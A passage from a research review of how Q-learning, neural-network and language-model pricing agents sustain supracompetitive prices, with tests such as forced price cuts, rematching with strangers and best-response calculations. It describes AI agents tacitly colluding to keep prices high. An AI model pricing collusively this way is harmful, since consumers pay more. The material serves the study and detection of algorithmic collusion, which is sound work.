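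The comparison across rivals is better evidence. Across all nine rivals, the agents' mean collusion index was 0.155, compared with 0.67 when they played their training partners. It ranged from 0.12 against the rival fixed at the Nash price to 0.22 against the rival fixed at the monopoly price. These figures must describe the tested agent's own price, because a rival at the monopoly price would by itself raise a two-firm average above 0.4. They correspond to prices of about 1.53 and 1.57, while the most profitable replies to the two rivals are 1.47 and 1.66. On average, the agents charged 4 or 5 cents more against the monopoly-price rival, though the most profitable replies differ by 19 cents. A few agents could have adjusted well, but the small average difference makes it unlikely that many did.

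A Q-table can hold a general habit of punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled in two tables of the same size by hand and tested them against a rival that cooperated, dropped to the lowest price for five periods and then came back. One table punished for exactly those five periods and then went back to cooperating. The other, which used its own last price to keep track of whether it was already punishing, never stopped. Q-learning could have arrived at either rule. They explain that it didn't because, as random exploration fades, two agents visit only a small group of states around their usual prices. Most other rows still hold their initial values or values based on only a few visits, and a scripted rival soon takes play into those rows.

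### Language models against rules and random prices

Language-model agents have done better against simple scripted rivals, though the evidence is limited and each result below comes from a single run. Bichler and colleagues ran an agent of the kind Fish and colleagues designed in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer and tied sellers split them. Sellers could choose from 21 prices between cost and the most customers would pay. Each rival followed a fixed rule for reacting to what happened.

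One of these rules, undercut-last, undercuts the agent's price from the previous period. Against it, the agent took 84 percent of the profit over 86 periods. Every five periods the agent jumped to the highest price and lost that period's sales, then lowered its price each period to stay just below the rule's until the next jump.

Bichler and colleagues report that the agent earns 58 percent of the monopoly profit, which is close to the most it can earn by repeatedly jumping to the top price and then undercutting the rule. If the top price earns a margin of 20 price steps and the rule undercuts by one step, the rule charges 19 after a jump. The agent can then take the whole market at 18, 16, 14 and 12. Over five periods, including the jump, it earns 0 + 18 + 16 + 14 + 12 = 60 steps, or 12 per period, which is 60 percent of the monopoly profit. A four-period cycle also averages 12, and cycles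 of three or six periods average less.

Conditioned retaliation cannot explain the jumps, because an agent that meets low prices with low prices would follow the rule's price down to cost. Jumping gives up a sale now to get a higher price from the rival next time. But the agent had a growing record of the rival's behavior and could have found the cycle by trial and error. If the agent jumped early and had already written in its notes how it expected the rival to respond, that would be stronger evidence of prediction than the final share of profit.

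The same set-up gave a less favourable result against a rule called win-up-lose-down, which raises its price by one step after a sale and lowers it by one step after a period without sales. From the third period the agent charged exactly the rule's price. Each tie counted as a sale for the rule, so both prices climbed to the maximum by period 21 and stayed there, with the profit split equally. The agent had led its rival up to the monopoly price, but it then earned only 10 steps per period when more was available. It could have charged 19 while the rule was at 20, taken the whole market, and then tied at 19 to bring the rule back up. Alternating like this earns 19 and 9.5 in turn, an average of 14.25. A habit of matching the rival's last move would explain the run about as well as a forecast does.

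An unresponsive rival can also set its prices at random. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) added a third seller to a market with two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents. In each period, this seller drew a random price between about 1.43 and 1.52, regardless of what the agents did. Garra used the P1 and P2 prompts from Fish and colleagues, with seven runs for each, and recalculated the benchmarks for three sellers, which gave a Nash price of 1.39 and a monopoly price of 1.56.

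Without the third seller, the collusion index was 0.569 under P1 and −0.166 under P2. With the third seller, it fell to −0.367 and −0.571, and no run ended above the new Nash price. The agents' average prices were then 1.33 under P1 and 1.29 under P2. In both cases, an agent would have earned slightly more in the period by charging about 1.37, given what the other agent and the third seller were charging. So the agents had stopped keeping prices high, but they had not settled on the best reply.

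Garra designed the random seller as a regulatory measure, and it is a poor test of opponent modelling. A third seller increases competition regardless of how the agents model it, and the two language models could still react to each other. A cleaner design would keep two firms and replace one of them.

One experiment by Keppo and colleagues comes closer. Its agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, in the two-firm logit market. One agent saw both firms' past prices, while the other saw only its own prices, sales and profits. Over ten runs, the average price was 7 percent above the Nash level, compared with 22 percent for pairs in which both agents had full information.

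In the run the paper describes in detail, the agent without access to rival prices held 1.60 and did not follow when the informed agent tried higher prices. In period 41 the informed agent began testing 1.55, writing that its opponent had consistently stayed at 1.60, which left room to gain customers by charging a little less. It settled at 1.55. The best one-period reply to 1.60 is about 1.53, and 1.55 captures roughly nine-tenths of the available gain. An agent that models its opponent should behave much like this against a rival that doesn't react.

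However, the larger model may simply be charging five cents less than its rival. Keppo and colleagues also paired the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version. In the run they describe, the smaller model settled near 1.80 and the larger one at 1.75, again five cents lower. The best one-period reply to 1.80 is about 1.61. The larger model may have stayed above that because it expected retaliation, but the five-cent rule fits both runs equally well. Fixing the rival's price at 1.80 and telling the agent that it is fixed would separate the two explanations. An agent following the rule would charge 1.75, while one that plans should go down to about 1.61.

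### Rematching trained agents

A stranger is an agent that learned its policy against a different rival. In their 2020 study, Calvano and colleagues paired strangers and let them keep learning. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the average profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then partly recovered, but only after tens of thousands more periods. Calvano and colleagues described the coordination as "almost completely pair-specific".

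In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) paired agents that had not trained together and kept their policies frozen. They argue that a firm would normally train a pricing program offline and then put it in a market with competitors it has never faced, so results from the training market are weak evidence of what happens after launch.

They trained Q-learning agents in the same logit market, with 20 possible prices, then paired agents from different sessions. Some sessions differed only in the random numbers used in training, and others also differed in the market's parameters. The high prices disappeared in the new pairings and did not return however long play continued. Prices were close to the one-shot Nash level, most clearly when the two training markets had been almost identical. Switching learning back on restored collusion, but only after many periods.

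Eschenbaum and colleagues call this overfitting, the machine-learning term for a rule that fits its training data too closely to work on new cases. Here the agents had fitted their rules to one partner's habits. In a further experiment, agents that could see only their own last price did, in some markets, still charge high prices when paired with strangers.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the frozen test on a much larger scale, with 2,000 random matchings among agents from their 1,024 pairs. The collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and prices ended below the Nash level in 7.4 percent of matchings. The same agents reached a similar index, 0.155, against scripted rivals, so the identity of the unfamiliar rival seems to make little difference.

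One possible explanation is that the strangers were used to different prices. The audit tested this by matching agents whose original pairs had settled on the same price, and the index was no better, at 0.138. Matched agents should hold their shared price if play starts there. If both are used to 1.78 and both start by charging 1.78, each looks up that row of its table and charges 1.78 again. But the reported index averages over all 225 possible starting points, and from nearly all of these the agents have to reach the shared price through other rows. Those rows fitted together in the original pairs, but two strangers tuned theirs to different partners.

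The failure shows that the high prices depended on the original pairing. It is evidence against a general punishment reflex as much as against a general ability to model opponents, because the agent would have carried either into the new pairing. The agent may still have had something like a model of its original partner, since an agent with an accurate but fixed picture of one rival would also fail with the next. But a fixed picture is not opponent modelling in the sense used here, which requires an estimate that new evidence can change.

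Low prices against a stranger are not necessarily a mistake, either. If the stranger charges close to the Nash price, the best reply is also close to the Nash price. Showing that an agent has handled a new rival badly requires comparing its profit with the most it could have earned against that rival. This comparison is equally informative for agents that trained together.

### Mixed pairs and human competitors

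Rematching means something different for language models, because two such agents have never trained together in the market and so are, in one sense, always strangers. Two copies of one model still share a way of making decisions, and pairing different models tests whether high prices depend on this similarity.

When Keppo and colleagues paired two models of unequal size, prices were 21 percent above the Nash level, almost the same as for two identical models, although the agents took 458 periods on average to settle instead of 195. They also paired the larger model with a Q-learning agent that had trained against another Q-learning agent. Prices ended 2 percent above Nash when the Q-learning agent was frozen and 8 percent above when it kept learning. In ten runs of each kind, the two agents' prices never stayed close together for the 100 periods required to count as settled.

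The two sets of figures are not fully comparable because, for runs that never settled, Keppo and colleagues report the lower of the two final prices, which makes the drop look larger than an average of both would. The language model's written reasoning still fits a breakdown. In one run, the model kept its price at 1.59 for a while to encourage stability, then followed the Q-learning agent down to 1.51.

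Keppo and colleagues suggest that the Q-learning agent cannot interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate. For this test, the language model's failure might be more interesting. A frozen Q-learning agent always answers the same pair of prices with the same price, so a good enough observer could work out its reactions and plan around them. A language-model agent did roughly this against undercut-last. But a table with 225 rows is much harder to work out than a one-line rule, especially from the last 100 periods of history, so the failure may reflect how hard the rival is to model more than the lack of any model of it.

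Lee ran the broadest mixing experiment. Besides the four-firm markets with a single model, it included six combinations of two models and one market with all four models, each with 20 runs. The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could be due to chance.

Results varied widely between combinations. Gemini and Claude together reached 0.92, above the average of 0.76 for their separate markets. Claude and DeepSeek reached 0.33, below their average of 0.52. The market with all four models reached 0.02, against an average of 0.40. With 20 runs per combination and seven comparisons, none of these effects is statistically significant after Lee's correction for multiple testing, so the overall pattern deserves more weight than any one number.

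Gemini and Claude often kept their prices high when strangers replaced their rivals, while the Q-learning agents did not. Lee's data on individual price changes suggest a reason that has little to do with predicting rivals. Gemini opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. Prices came down over the first 30 periods and then mostly stopped moving. In that early phase, both models responded to a new undercut by cutting their own price about half the time. Later, Gemini did so 22 percent of the time and Claude 18 percent. An agent that starts high, lowers its price for a while and then holds it steady will keep prices up in many different markets without needing to estimate what its rivals will do.

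Human competitors are the strangers that a pricing agent is most likely to meet in practice. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) formally models a market in which some sellers use AI agents and others set prices by hand over many rounds. The cheapest seller wins all the demand, so sellers have a strong incentive to undercut each other. If two sellers with no costs share the market at a price of 1, each earns 0.5, but one that drops its price to 0.9 earns 0.9 in that round.

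Real markets also provide some evidence. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. This resembles the rematching results, but margins cannot show why the software raised them only when it faced other software. It may have failed to cooperate with a human-run station, or it may have correctly predicted that the other station would not follow a price increase.

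If a trained agent kept its prices high with every stranger it met, that would show that its learned behavior carries over to new rivals, but not that it was predicting what they would do. Two tit-for-tat agents from unrelated sessions will both charge High from the first period on, as will two agents that always charge High. A better test uses several strangers with identical past prices but different rules. Suppose the agent gets an accurate description of each rival it faces, one fixed at High, one playing tit-for-tat and one playing grim trigger, all of which have charged High so far, with δ at 0.9. A planner charges Low against the fixed rival and High against the other two, whereas a tit-for-tat agent charges High against all three.

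## Price cuts of unfamiliar size, and price rises

A new rival charges many unfamiliar prices, so it is hard to tell which of them caused the agent to respond poorly. A narrower test keeps the agent's usual rival but forces that rival to charge one unusual price for one period. An agent that predicts consequences can work out a reply to any price, while an agent that retaliates by habit can only give whatever response its training happened to leave in its policy for that price.

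### Running the test

This is a broader version of the impulse-response test, and it again starts from frozen agents whose prices have settled. It has four steps:

1. Find out which prices came up often in training. Choose several cuts that rarely or never did, some price rises, and a few familiar cuts for comparison.
2. Make two copies of the market. In one copy, force the rival to charge the chosen price for a single period. Leave the other copy alone.
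3. Record how far the agent's next price is from its price in the undisturbed copy, in which direction, and how many periods pass before the two copies agree again.
4. Go back to the settled prices before forcing the next one. Then repeat the whole series with the agents' roles reversed.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, use copied markets to test language models. Because a language model's answers vary from call to call, both copies use the same random seeds, so in principle only the forced price can make them differ. In test runs without a forced price, the two copies agreed in 94 to 98 percent of calls for models that Tran and Yu ran themselves, but in only 23 to 45 percent for OpenAI's models, which adds noise to comparisons for those models.

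They report the response per unit of the rival's cut. If both firms charge 1.81 and the agent matches the rival's cut to 1.63, the response is 1. A response above zero isn't necessarily retaliation, because a firm that maximizes its current profit and expects the lower price to last also lowers its own price, by 0.29 to 0.44 per unit of the rival's cut.

An example in *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) shows why the roles need reversing. In a market with only a high and a low price, firm A charges Low only after it has undercut firm B. Firm B charges Low only after firm A has undercut it. If an experimenter forces A to cut, both firms charge Low in the next period and then return to High, and A loses money overall unless it is very impatient. This looks like a punished price cut. But if the experimenter forces B to cut, A keeps charging High, so B could undercut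 it forever.

### What "unfamiliar" means

For a Q-table, an unfamiliar cut is one that leads to a row whose entries were barely updated in training. By a simple count, the standard market has few such rows. Calvano and colleagues calculate that random exploration alone updates each entry about 20 times on average, after which the starting value makes up only about 3 percent of the entry.

The timing of those updates matters more than their number. A rarely used cell is updated by chance only when both firms' prices in the last period and the agent's own current price are all random. This happens mostly early in training, and because exploration fades on the same schedule for both agents, the rival's current price is also random in about three-quarters of these updates. The cell's value therefore mostly reflects earnings against a rival that chose prices at random. A more useful count would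 include only updates from late in training, when the rival was already following its own table.

A Q-table treats its 15 prices as unordered labels, so learning about a cut to 1.66 leaves the row for 1.70 unchanged. A neural network can generalize across prices because each update also shifts its estimates for nearby prices. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, trained neural-network agents in the same market with a continuous range of prices. If an unfamiliar cut lies between prices that were common in training, the network's response will probably blend what it learned about them. A cut beyond the range of its training is a harder test, since nothing in training constrained the response there.

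For a language model, the natural definition of an unfamiliar price is one that does not appear in the history in its prompt. This is a weaker kind of unfamiliarity, because the model has almost certainly read about price wars in its general training. The forced cut also puts a new number into the prompt, so a model that matches the cut exactly may only be copying that number. When Tran and Yu added a line with a reference price of 1.34 to the prompts of 19 small models they had trained to set prices, 12 of the models held that price instead of the one they had learned.

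### How severe a reply needs to be

A reasoning agent doesn't have to punish large price cuts harder than small ones, as the standard market shows.

The most profitable cut from the monopoly price of 1.925, to about 1.66, gains 0.074 for one period, as shown earlier. A cut to 1.90 gains only 0.012. Now suppose the agent answers any cut with one period at the Nash price, after which both firms go back to 1.925. In the punishment period the rival can earn at most 0.2229 instead of 0.3375. With δ at 0.95, that costs it

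0.95 × (0.3375 − 0.2229) ≈ 0.109

This is more than the gain from either cut. One fixed punishment deters every one-period cut, so an agent that had reasoned it through could sensibly respond to all of them in the same way. Uniform punishment therefore doesn't show that the agent is acting by reflex.

Milder replies to small cuts can make sense. A single period with both firms pricing at about 1.79 would cancel the gain from a cut to 1.90, while a cut to 1.66 would require a shared price of about 1.56. The punisher also loses profit in these periods, so it would save money by matching the punishment to the cut. But this matters only if cuts happen despite the threat, for instance by accident, because if the threat always works, the agent never has to carry it out.

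A tit-for-tat agent copies its rival's price, so it automatically responds more strongly to larger cuts. Graded punishment therefore doesn't prove that an agent is reasoning. An erratic response, such as a price war after cuts to 1.70 and 1.62 but not after a cut to 1.66, would count against forecasting. Neighboring cuts have nearly the same effect on profit, so a planner would need a special reason to treat the middle one differently.

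### What Q-learning agents do after cuts of different sizes

Calvano and colleagues forced cuts of every size that their price grid allowed. From a starting price of 1.78, the other firm cut its price by an average of 13 percent whether the forced price was 1.74 or 1.43. A firm that maximized current profit and expected the cut to last would have charged about 1.59 after the shallow cut and 1.46 after the deep one.

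The starting price made more difference. Agents that had settled on 1.62 lowered their price by 4 to 8 percent, and agents that had settled on 1.93 lowered it by 16 to 19 percent, so both groups' new prices were mostly between 1.5 and 1.6. The agent that had made the forced cut also moved into this range. It raised its price after a deep cut, lowered it further after a shallow one, and on average finished just above its rival.

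Calvano and colleagues interpret these replies as punishment, and such blunt punishment would be rational. But the replies could also be left over from early training. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that the best price on this grid against a rival that prices at random is 1.58. If the entries for unusual states still mostly reflect a random rival, an agent would charge about 1.58 after a cut of any size, without having learned to punish. The observed replies are close to 1.58, but this is only suggestive, because later updates and the value of future periods also affect the entries.

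The averages also hide a lot of variation. Den Boer and colleagues object that different price paths in individual sessions could produce the same average. Calvano and colleagues write that punishment varies in intensity "rather capriciously" with the distance from the long-run prices. That description fits separately learned entries better than a forecast, although it does not rule out that some agents learned a consistent rule.

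### Why would anyone punish a price rise?

Forcing the rival to raise its price seems like a good way to distinguish punishment from a mere reaction to unusual prices. When both firms charge 1.78, each earns 0.323. If one raises its price to 1.925, its profit falls to 0.262 and the other firm's rises to 0.395. The firm that raised its price has lost customers to the other firm, which therefore has nothing to deter by punishing it.

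In *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, Epivent and Lambin (2024) found that Q-learning agents start aggressive price wars after price rises as well as cuts. Some of the agents settled on outcomes worse than the Nash outcome and punished departures from them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that when the grid of available prices was below the Nash level, the agents punished price increases towards that level.

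Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on their own frozen agents by forcing one firm to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 of 1,024 pairs, the other firm lowered its price, from 1.78 to about 1.51 on average. Both prices then recovered, as they do after a cut.

The cut to 1.51 is too large to fit an attempt to take customers from the firm that had raised its price. A firm seeking a quick profit would have charged about 1.66 if it expected the rise to last, or about 1.60 if it expected the other firm to return to 1.78. At 1.51, it gives up more margin than the extra customers are worth. It could also have followed the rise, which would have earned each firm 0.3375 per period if the other had stayed at 1.925.

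In their 2023 follow-up, Calvano and colleagues reply that punishing price rises is compatible with genuine collusion. The usual version of grim trigger also punishes them, since it goes to the Nash price after any departure from the agreed price, upward or downward. They admit to being puzzled that agents learn this by trial and error, without any analytical understanding of the market, and call for more research.

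The reply is correct about definitions. A rule that punishes every departure from a high price also punishes price cuts, so it can keep the price high, and Epivent and Lambin agree that such behavior can be part of an equilibrium. But the reply leaves open whether the agent predicts anything, because grim trigger is a fixed rule that a few lines of code can carry out.

A further difficulty affects cuts as well as rises. After the forced period, the other firm goes back to its own table, which usually leads it to a low price too. Calvano and colleagues map one session in full, and from every pair of prices except the settled one, both firms first move towards low prices and then climb back together. An agent that forecast this accurately would expect its rival to charge around 1.5, and its best reply for that period would be about 1.49. An observed price of 1.51 is close to that. So an agent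 that starts a price war after a rise could, in principle, be responding correctly to a rival that is about to do the same.

An experimenter can remove this ambiguity by also scripting the forced firm's later prices. If the agent has good evidence that the firm will return to 1.78 in the next period whatever the agent does, dropping to 1.51 is clearly a mistake.

### Reading the replies from the table

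With a frozen table, the experimenter can also look up the agent's reply to every possible rival price. For the rows in which an agent had just charged its usual price, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso listed its reply to each of the 15 prices the rival might have charged, which economists call a reaction function. They compared it with the replies that would earn the most in a single period, which rise steadily with the rival's price.

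Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compared the two lists using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the lists always rise together, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one falls whenever the other rises. The mean across 2,048 agents was 0.18, and individual agents ranged from −0.70 to 0.84. The researchers conclude that the agents follow no best-response logic away from their usual prices.

The mean is weaker evidence against punishment than it looks. A perfect grim trigger charges 1.78 if the rival charged 1.78 and the Nash price after anything else. Its replies are the same for 14 of the 15 prices, so it would score only about 0.1. A rule that punished cuts but tolerated rises would score about 0.85. The average agent is therefore far from a rule that punishes only cuts, but no further from best-response logic than a perfect grim trigger would be.

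The spread between agents is harder to explain away. Neither rule can produce a score far below zero if the settled price is in the upper half of the grid, as it usually is. An agent that scores near −0.70 tends to charge more after its rival charges less, which makes no sense as punishment or as an attempt to earn more that period.

### A return that would follow anything

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso show that the later recovery in prices is very weak evidence of punishment, though it had also been counted as evidence because it looked as if the agents had agreed to forgive. A frozen pair of agents is deterministic and has only 225 possible states, so its play must eventually repeat. The pair of prices, or cycle of pairs, that it settles into is called an attractor.

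Of the 1,024 trained pairs, 914 (89.3 percent) had only one attractor, and all 225 starting points led to it. Prices in such a market will therefore return after a small cut, a huge cut, a rise or a change by both firms at once. Calvano and colleagues found almost the same thing in 92 percent of their sessions, but took it as a sign that the agents had learned to restart cooperation.

To see how much of this came from training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the same test on 1,024 pairs of tables filled with random numbers:

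| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which prices returned exactly | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average periods until the return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Average number of attractors | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Share of starting points leading to the main attractor | 99.3% | 77.5% |

Agents that have learned nothing return to their earlier prices in seven out of ten trials. Training makes the return faster and more reliable, and raises the prices to which agents return. Studies of algorithmic collusion seldom include a control like this. One that does, *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), measures how similar an agent's price paths are after ten random cuts, and does the same for tables that training updated only once.

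However, a single attractor doesn't show that punishment is absent. In the two-price market, den Boer and colleagues describe a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, which charges High if both firms charged the same price last time and Low if they did not. If both firms use it and one cuts its price, both charge Low once and then return to High. When the firms are patient enough, this is an equilibrium with real punishment, and it too leads back to High from every starting point. The attractor results therefore show only that a return to High is not evidence of punishment.

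### Networks and language models

Frick's neural-network agents appear to respond in proportion to the size of a price cut. In a run that he maps in full, prices can settle at two levels, the Nash price and a price slightly above the monopoly price. Prices climb back to the higher level after a small forced cut, but go to the lower level and stay there after a larger one. Other runs have one or two such levels, at different prices.

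The frozen network is a fixed function of last period's two prices, and those prices alone determine which resting point play will reach. An observer might still conclude that the agents forgive small price cuts and respond firmly to large ones. Because the function is smooth, nearby cuts tend to get similar replies, so the behavior looks more considered than the uneven replies in a Q-table. This smoothness can come from how networks learn, without any forecast of the rival.

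Tran and Yu's small language models provide better evidence about familiar and unfamiliar cuts, because the researchers controlled what the models encountered in training. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters against a scripted cheater, a rival that undercut the monopoly price by 10 to 25 percent in about half of all periods. Only a costly price war could stop the cheater, and only for a while. The model learned to match the cheater's last price but never learned to start a price war. When Tran and Yu paired the trained model with a copy of itself, each copy matched a 10 percent cut in full. The model also matched price rises.

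This is tit-for-tat, and although the agents apply the same rule to every cut, it rewards small cuts and deters large ones, which no one planned. The copies settled at 2.00, which is above the monopoly price. A matched cut of up to 5 percent brings both firms closer to the monopoly price, so the firm that makes it earns more. A matched cut of 20 percent takes both firms well below that price and loses money.

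In another experiment, Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of the model's answers to a cheat during training with a price war. The model then learned to wage price wars in all four training runs. In three of them, copies of the model did so only in situations like those in which Tran and Yu had forced it, which were after a cut from the monopoly price or early in a session. When one copy cut its price from 2.00 instead, the other only matched the cut once. An agent that understood what a price war achieves should have seen that it would be useful at 2.00 too. This is some of the clearest evidence so far of conditioned retaliation, because a modest change in the starting price was enough to prevent the price war.

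Tran and Yu tested GPT-5.2 without any training in the market, and it also matched a 10 percent cut almost exactly, with a response of 1.01. A firm that maximized current profit would have scored 0.37. The response is strong enough to count as retaliation, but copying the latest number in the prompt would also produce an exact match. A useful next step would be to look for cuts where the best reply is a price that isn't in the prompt.

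### Two equal cuts with different futures

Varying the size of a price cut has a basic weakness as a test, because a reflex can also depend on size. A better test keeps the size the same and varies what the cut implies about the rival's later prices.

Suppose both firms charge 1.925 and the rival drops to 1.66. In one version, the agent learns that this is a one-day clearance sale. The rival will return to 1.925 tomorrow and, as usual, will answer any undercutting with a period at the Nash price. In the other version, the agent learns that the rival's costs have fallen permanently and that the rival will charge 1.66 from now on, whatever the agent does. The price history is the same in both versions until the agent chooses.

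A reflex triggered by the size of the cut gives the same reply in both versions, but a patient forecaster has good reason to reply differently. After the clearance sale it should stay at 1.925, because undercutting would gain at most 0.074 and then lose 0.109. After the lasting cut, staying at 1.925 would earn only 0.200 per period, while a price of about 1.55 would earn 0.304. Even a forecaster that didn't believe in the threatened price war would choose different prices, about 1.66 after the clearance sale and 1.55 after the lasting cut.

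A difference in the right direction is informative, but finding no difference is less so, because a forecaster might distrust the announcement. A record of earlier announcements that proved true, preferably made to another seller, would make that distrust less likely.

The design cannot work on an ordinary Q-table, because both versions lead to the same row. An experimenter could add a sale signal to the table's inputs, but an agent trained with the signal might just learn a second habit, such as holding its price whenever the signal is on.

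A language model may associate the word "clearance" with temporary prices and react to the word alone. To test for this, the experimenter could announce a clearance sale that will last for 200 periods and a cost reduction that ends tonight. A forecaster should follow the stated durations, while an agent that responds to the vocabulary will treat the clearance sale as temporary and the cost reduction as lasting.

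The timing of the agent's return to the higher price is another check. Suppose the rival announces that it will charge 1.66 for exactly five periods and then 1.925 again, regardless of the agent's price during the sale. A forecaster whose goal is to avoid undercutting the rival after the sale will raise its price in the sixth period, when the rival does, while an agent that copies the rival's price from the previous period will raise its price in the seventh.

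No published study appears to have run the equal-cut comparison. Den Boer and colleagues recommend something close to it, which is to test permanent price cuts and rises as well as cuts that last one period. Calvano and colleagues forced some cuts to last five periods and saw much the same pattern as after one-period cuts, and Frick also tried five-period cuts. But the agents in those experiments had no information about how long a cut would last, so their first reply to a long cut could not differ from their first reply to a short one, whether or not they could look ahead.

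## Checking whether the agent misses profit against its own rival

An agent tested with forced prices or a new rival may respond poorly only because the conditions are unfamiliar. A fairer check is to keep the agent with its usual rival and calculate the most it could have earned against that rival. An agent that predicts this rival correctly and plans well should earn close to that maximum.

### Calculating the best plan

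The experimenter first freezes the rival. A frozen Q-learning rival always charges the same price after the same pair of past prices, so the agent can treat it as part of the environment, like the demand formula. Let the state s be the last prices of the agent and the rival, and let R(s) be the price the rival charges in that state. If the agent charges a, it earns π(a, R(s)) now, and the next state is (a, R(s)). The most it can earn from state s onward, V(s), satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

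V(s) = max over a of [π(a, R(s)) + δV(a, R(s))]

Each of the 225 states has one such equation, and dynamic programming solves them together. A computer can start with V at zero everywhere, work out the right-hand side for all 15 prices in every state, keep the highest result as the new V(s), and repeat. With δ at 0.95, each pass removes at least 5 percent of the largest remaining error, so about 270 passes shrink it to a millionth of its original size. The best response is to choose the price that gives the maximum in each state.

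The agent's own play satisfies a similar equation without the maximum. If f(s) is the price in the agent's table, the value of following the table is

W(s) = π(f(s), R(s)) + δW(f(s), R(s))

The missed profit is the gap between V and W in the state where the pair has settled, usually given as a percentage of W.

### One cut or a whole plan

Many studies check only whether a single forced price cut raises the agent's total profit. This compares W(s) with π(a, R(s)) + δW(a, R(s)), where the agent returns to its old rule after the first price. The Bellman equation uses V(a, R(s)) instead of W(a, R(s)), so the agent can also choose the best price in every later period.

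The difference matters even in the High/Low market. Suppose the rival charges Low in the period after the agent undercuts it and High otherwise. The agent always charges High, and δ is 0.9.

| Agent's plan | Profit in each period | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Always High | 10, 10, 10, 10, … | 100 |
| Low once, then High | 15, 2, 10, 10, … | 97.8 |
| Low twice, then High | 15, 5, 10, 10, … | 100.5 |
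| Always Low | 15, 5, 15, 5, … | 102.6 |

A single cut loses money, so the agent passes the simpler check. But much of the loss comes from the agent's own rule, which returns it to High just as the rival charges Low. The best plan is to always charge Low, because this rival never punishes twice in a row.

The experimenter would find the mistake by also running the one-step check in the state that follows a cut, where Low earns 5 and High earns 2. If no single change of price helps in any of the 225 states, W satisfies the Bellman equation and the agent's rule is a best response. Checking only the on-path states doesn't establish that the rule is a best response.

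### Losses of 0.2 percent and gains of 17.5 percent

The published figures for Q-learning agents seem to contradict each other. Calvano and colleagues use the term "Q-loss" for the payoff an agent loses by not playing a best response.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Q-loss in on-path states | 0.2% on average; both agents at a best response in about half of sessions |
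| Calvano and colleagues | Q-loss in all 225 states | 1.8% on average |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | One undercut, then the old rule | Unprofitable in 92% of pairs |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Best whole plan | Gains 17.5% on average |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, five pairs trained to the original stopping rule | Best whole plan | Gains 10.4% on average |

Calvano and colleagues conclude from the small Q-loss that even a very smart opponent could do little to exploit their trained agents. They add that high prices do not depend on poor optimization, since the profit gain was 0.85 both in the sessions they classed as equilibria and in the whole sample.

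Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their 1,024 pairs, a forced undercut raised the agent's profit by 0.035 in the first period but reduced it by 0.208 afterwards, in discounted terms. But the best complete plan against the rival earned more than the agent's own play for all but 124 of the 2,048 agents. The median gain was 16.2 percent and the largest was 93.7 percent. Both agents were playing a best response in only one pair.

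Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reconcile the two sets of results by interpreting the Q-loss as a one-step measure. In their interpretation, Calvano and colleagues tested whether the agent would gain by changing one price on the path and then following its own Q-table again.

The original documents support this only in part. Calvano and colleagues write that they held the rival's strategy fixed and solved a system of linear equations for the true Q-values. Equations that contain a maximum over the agent's next price are not linear, but they become linear if that price comes from the agent's own table, as in the one-step calculation. Their online appendix, however, describes the whole-plan calculation, because it defines the Q-loss as the percentage gap between the payoff from a best response to the rival's strategy and the payoff from the agent's actual strategy.

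The one-step reading fits the numbers better. When both firms charge 1.78, each earns 0.323 per period, or about 6.46 in total after discounting. The most profitable single undercut adds about 0.032, or 0.5 percent of that total, if the rival ignores it, so a one-step loss of 0.2 percent is not especially small. Calvano and colleagues report a mean Q-loss of 0.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. If the Q-loss covered whole plans, it would be hard to explain why five pairs trained in the original way could gain 10.4 percent on average.

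Small one-step losses can also add up to a large total, because the gain from a whole plan is the discounted sum of the one-step gains along it. With δ at 0.95, the discount weights sum to 20, so one-step gains of about 0.9 percent of discounted profit in each period would add up to roughly 17.5 percent. The average loss across all states is 1.8 percent, about twice the size needed.

The audit's explanation is therefore probably right, though the audit presents it only as an interpretation of the procedure. If it is right, the sessions that Calvano and colleagues counted as equilibria passed a test that is necessary but not sufficient for equilibrium. The programs are public, in *Data and Code for "Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing and collusion"* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), so rerunning them with both calculations could show whether the explanation is right.

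A gain of 17.5 percent is large for this market. When both firms charge 1.78, undercutting a rival that never reacted would raise profit by only about 10 percent, from 0.323 to 0.355 per period. Some of the best plans must therefore do more than undercut, perhaps by steering the rival into states where its table sets an even higher price. Unequal pairs probably also raise the average, because the firm with the higher price has more to gain from a change.

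### Retraining one agent against a frozen partner

Exact dynamic programming requires access to the rival's rule. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, instead lets a learning agent search for the better plan. He trains two Q-learning agents together until their policies are stable, then freezes one and restarts exploration for the other. The retrained agent faces a much easier learning problem than before because its partner no longer changes.

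In the standard market, the retrained agent found a more profitable strategy than its old one. For comparison, Courthoud retrained an agent against a partner that always charged the one-shot Nash price, and that agent's profit did not improve.

He also tried agents that could see only their own last price. These agents chose from five prices in a market with closer substitutes, and their prices still settled well above the Nash level. The partner could not see a forced cut, so it kept its price up. The agent that had made the cut then lowered its price further for a few periods and lost profit. A single cut was unprofitable only because of this reaction. Since the partner could not react, a planner would have kept undercutting, and the retrained agent did learn to earn more.

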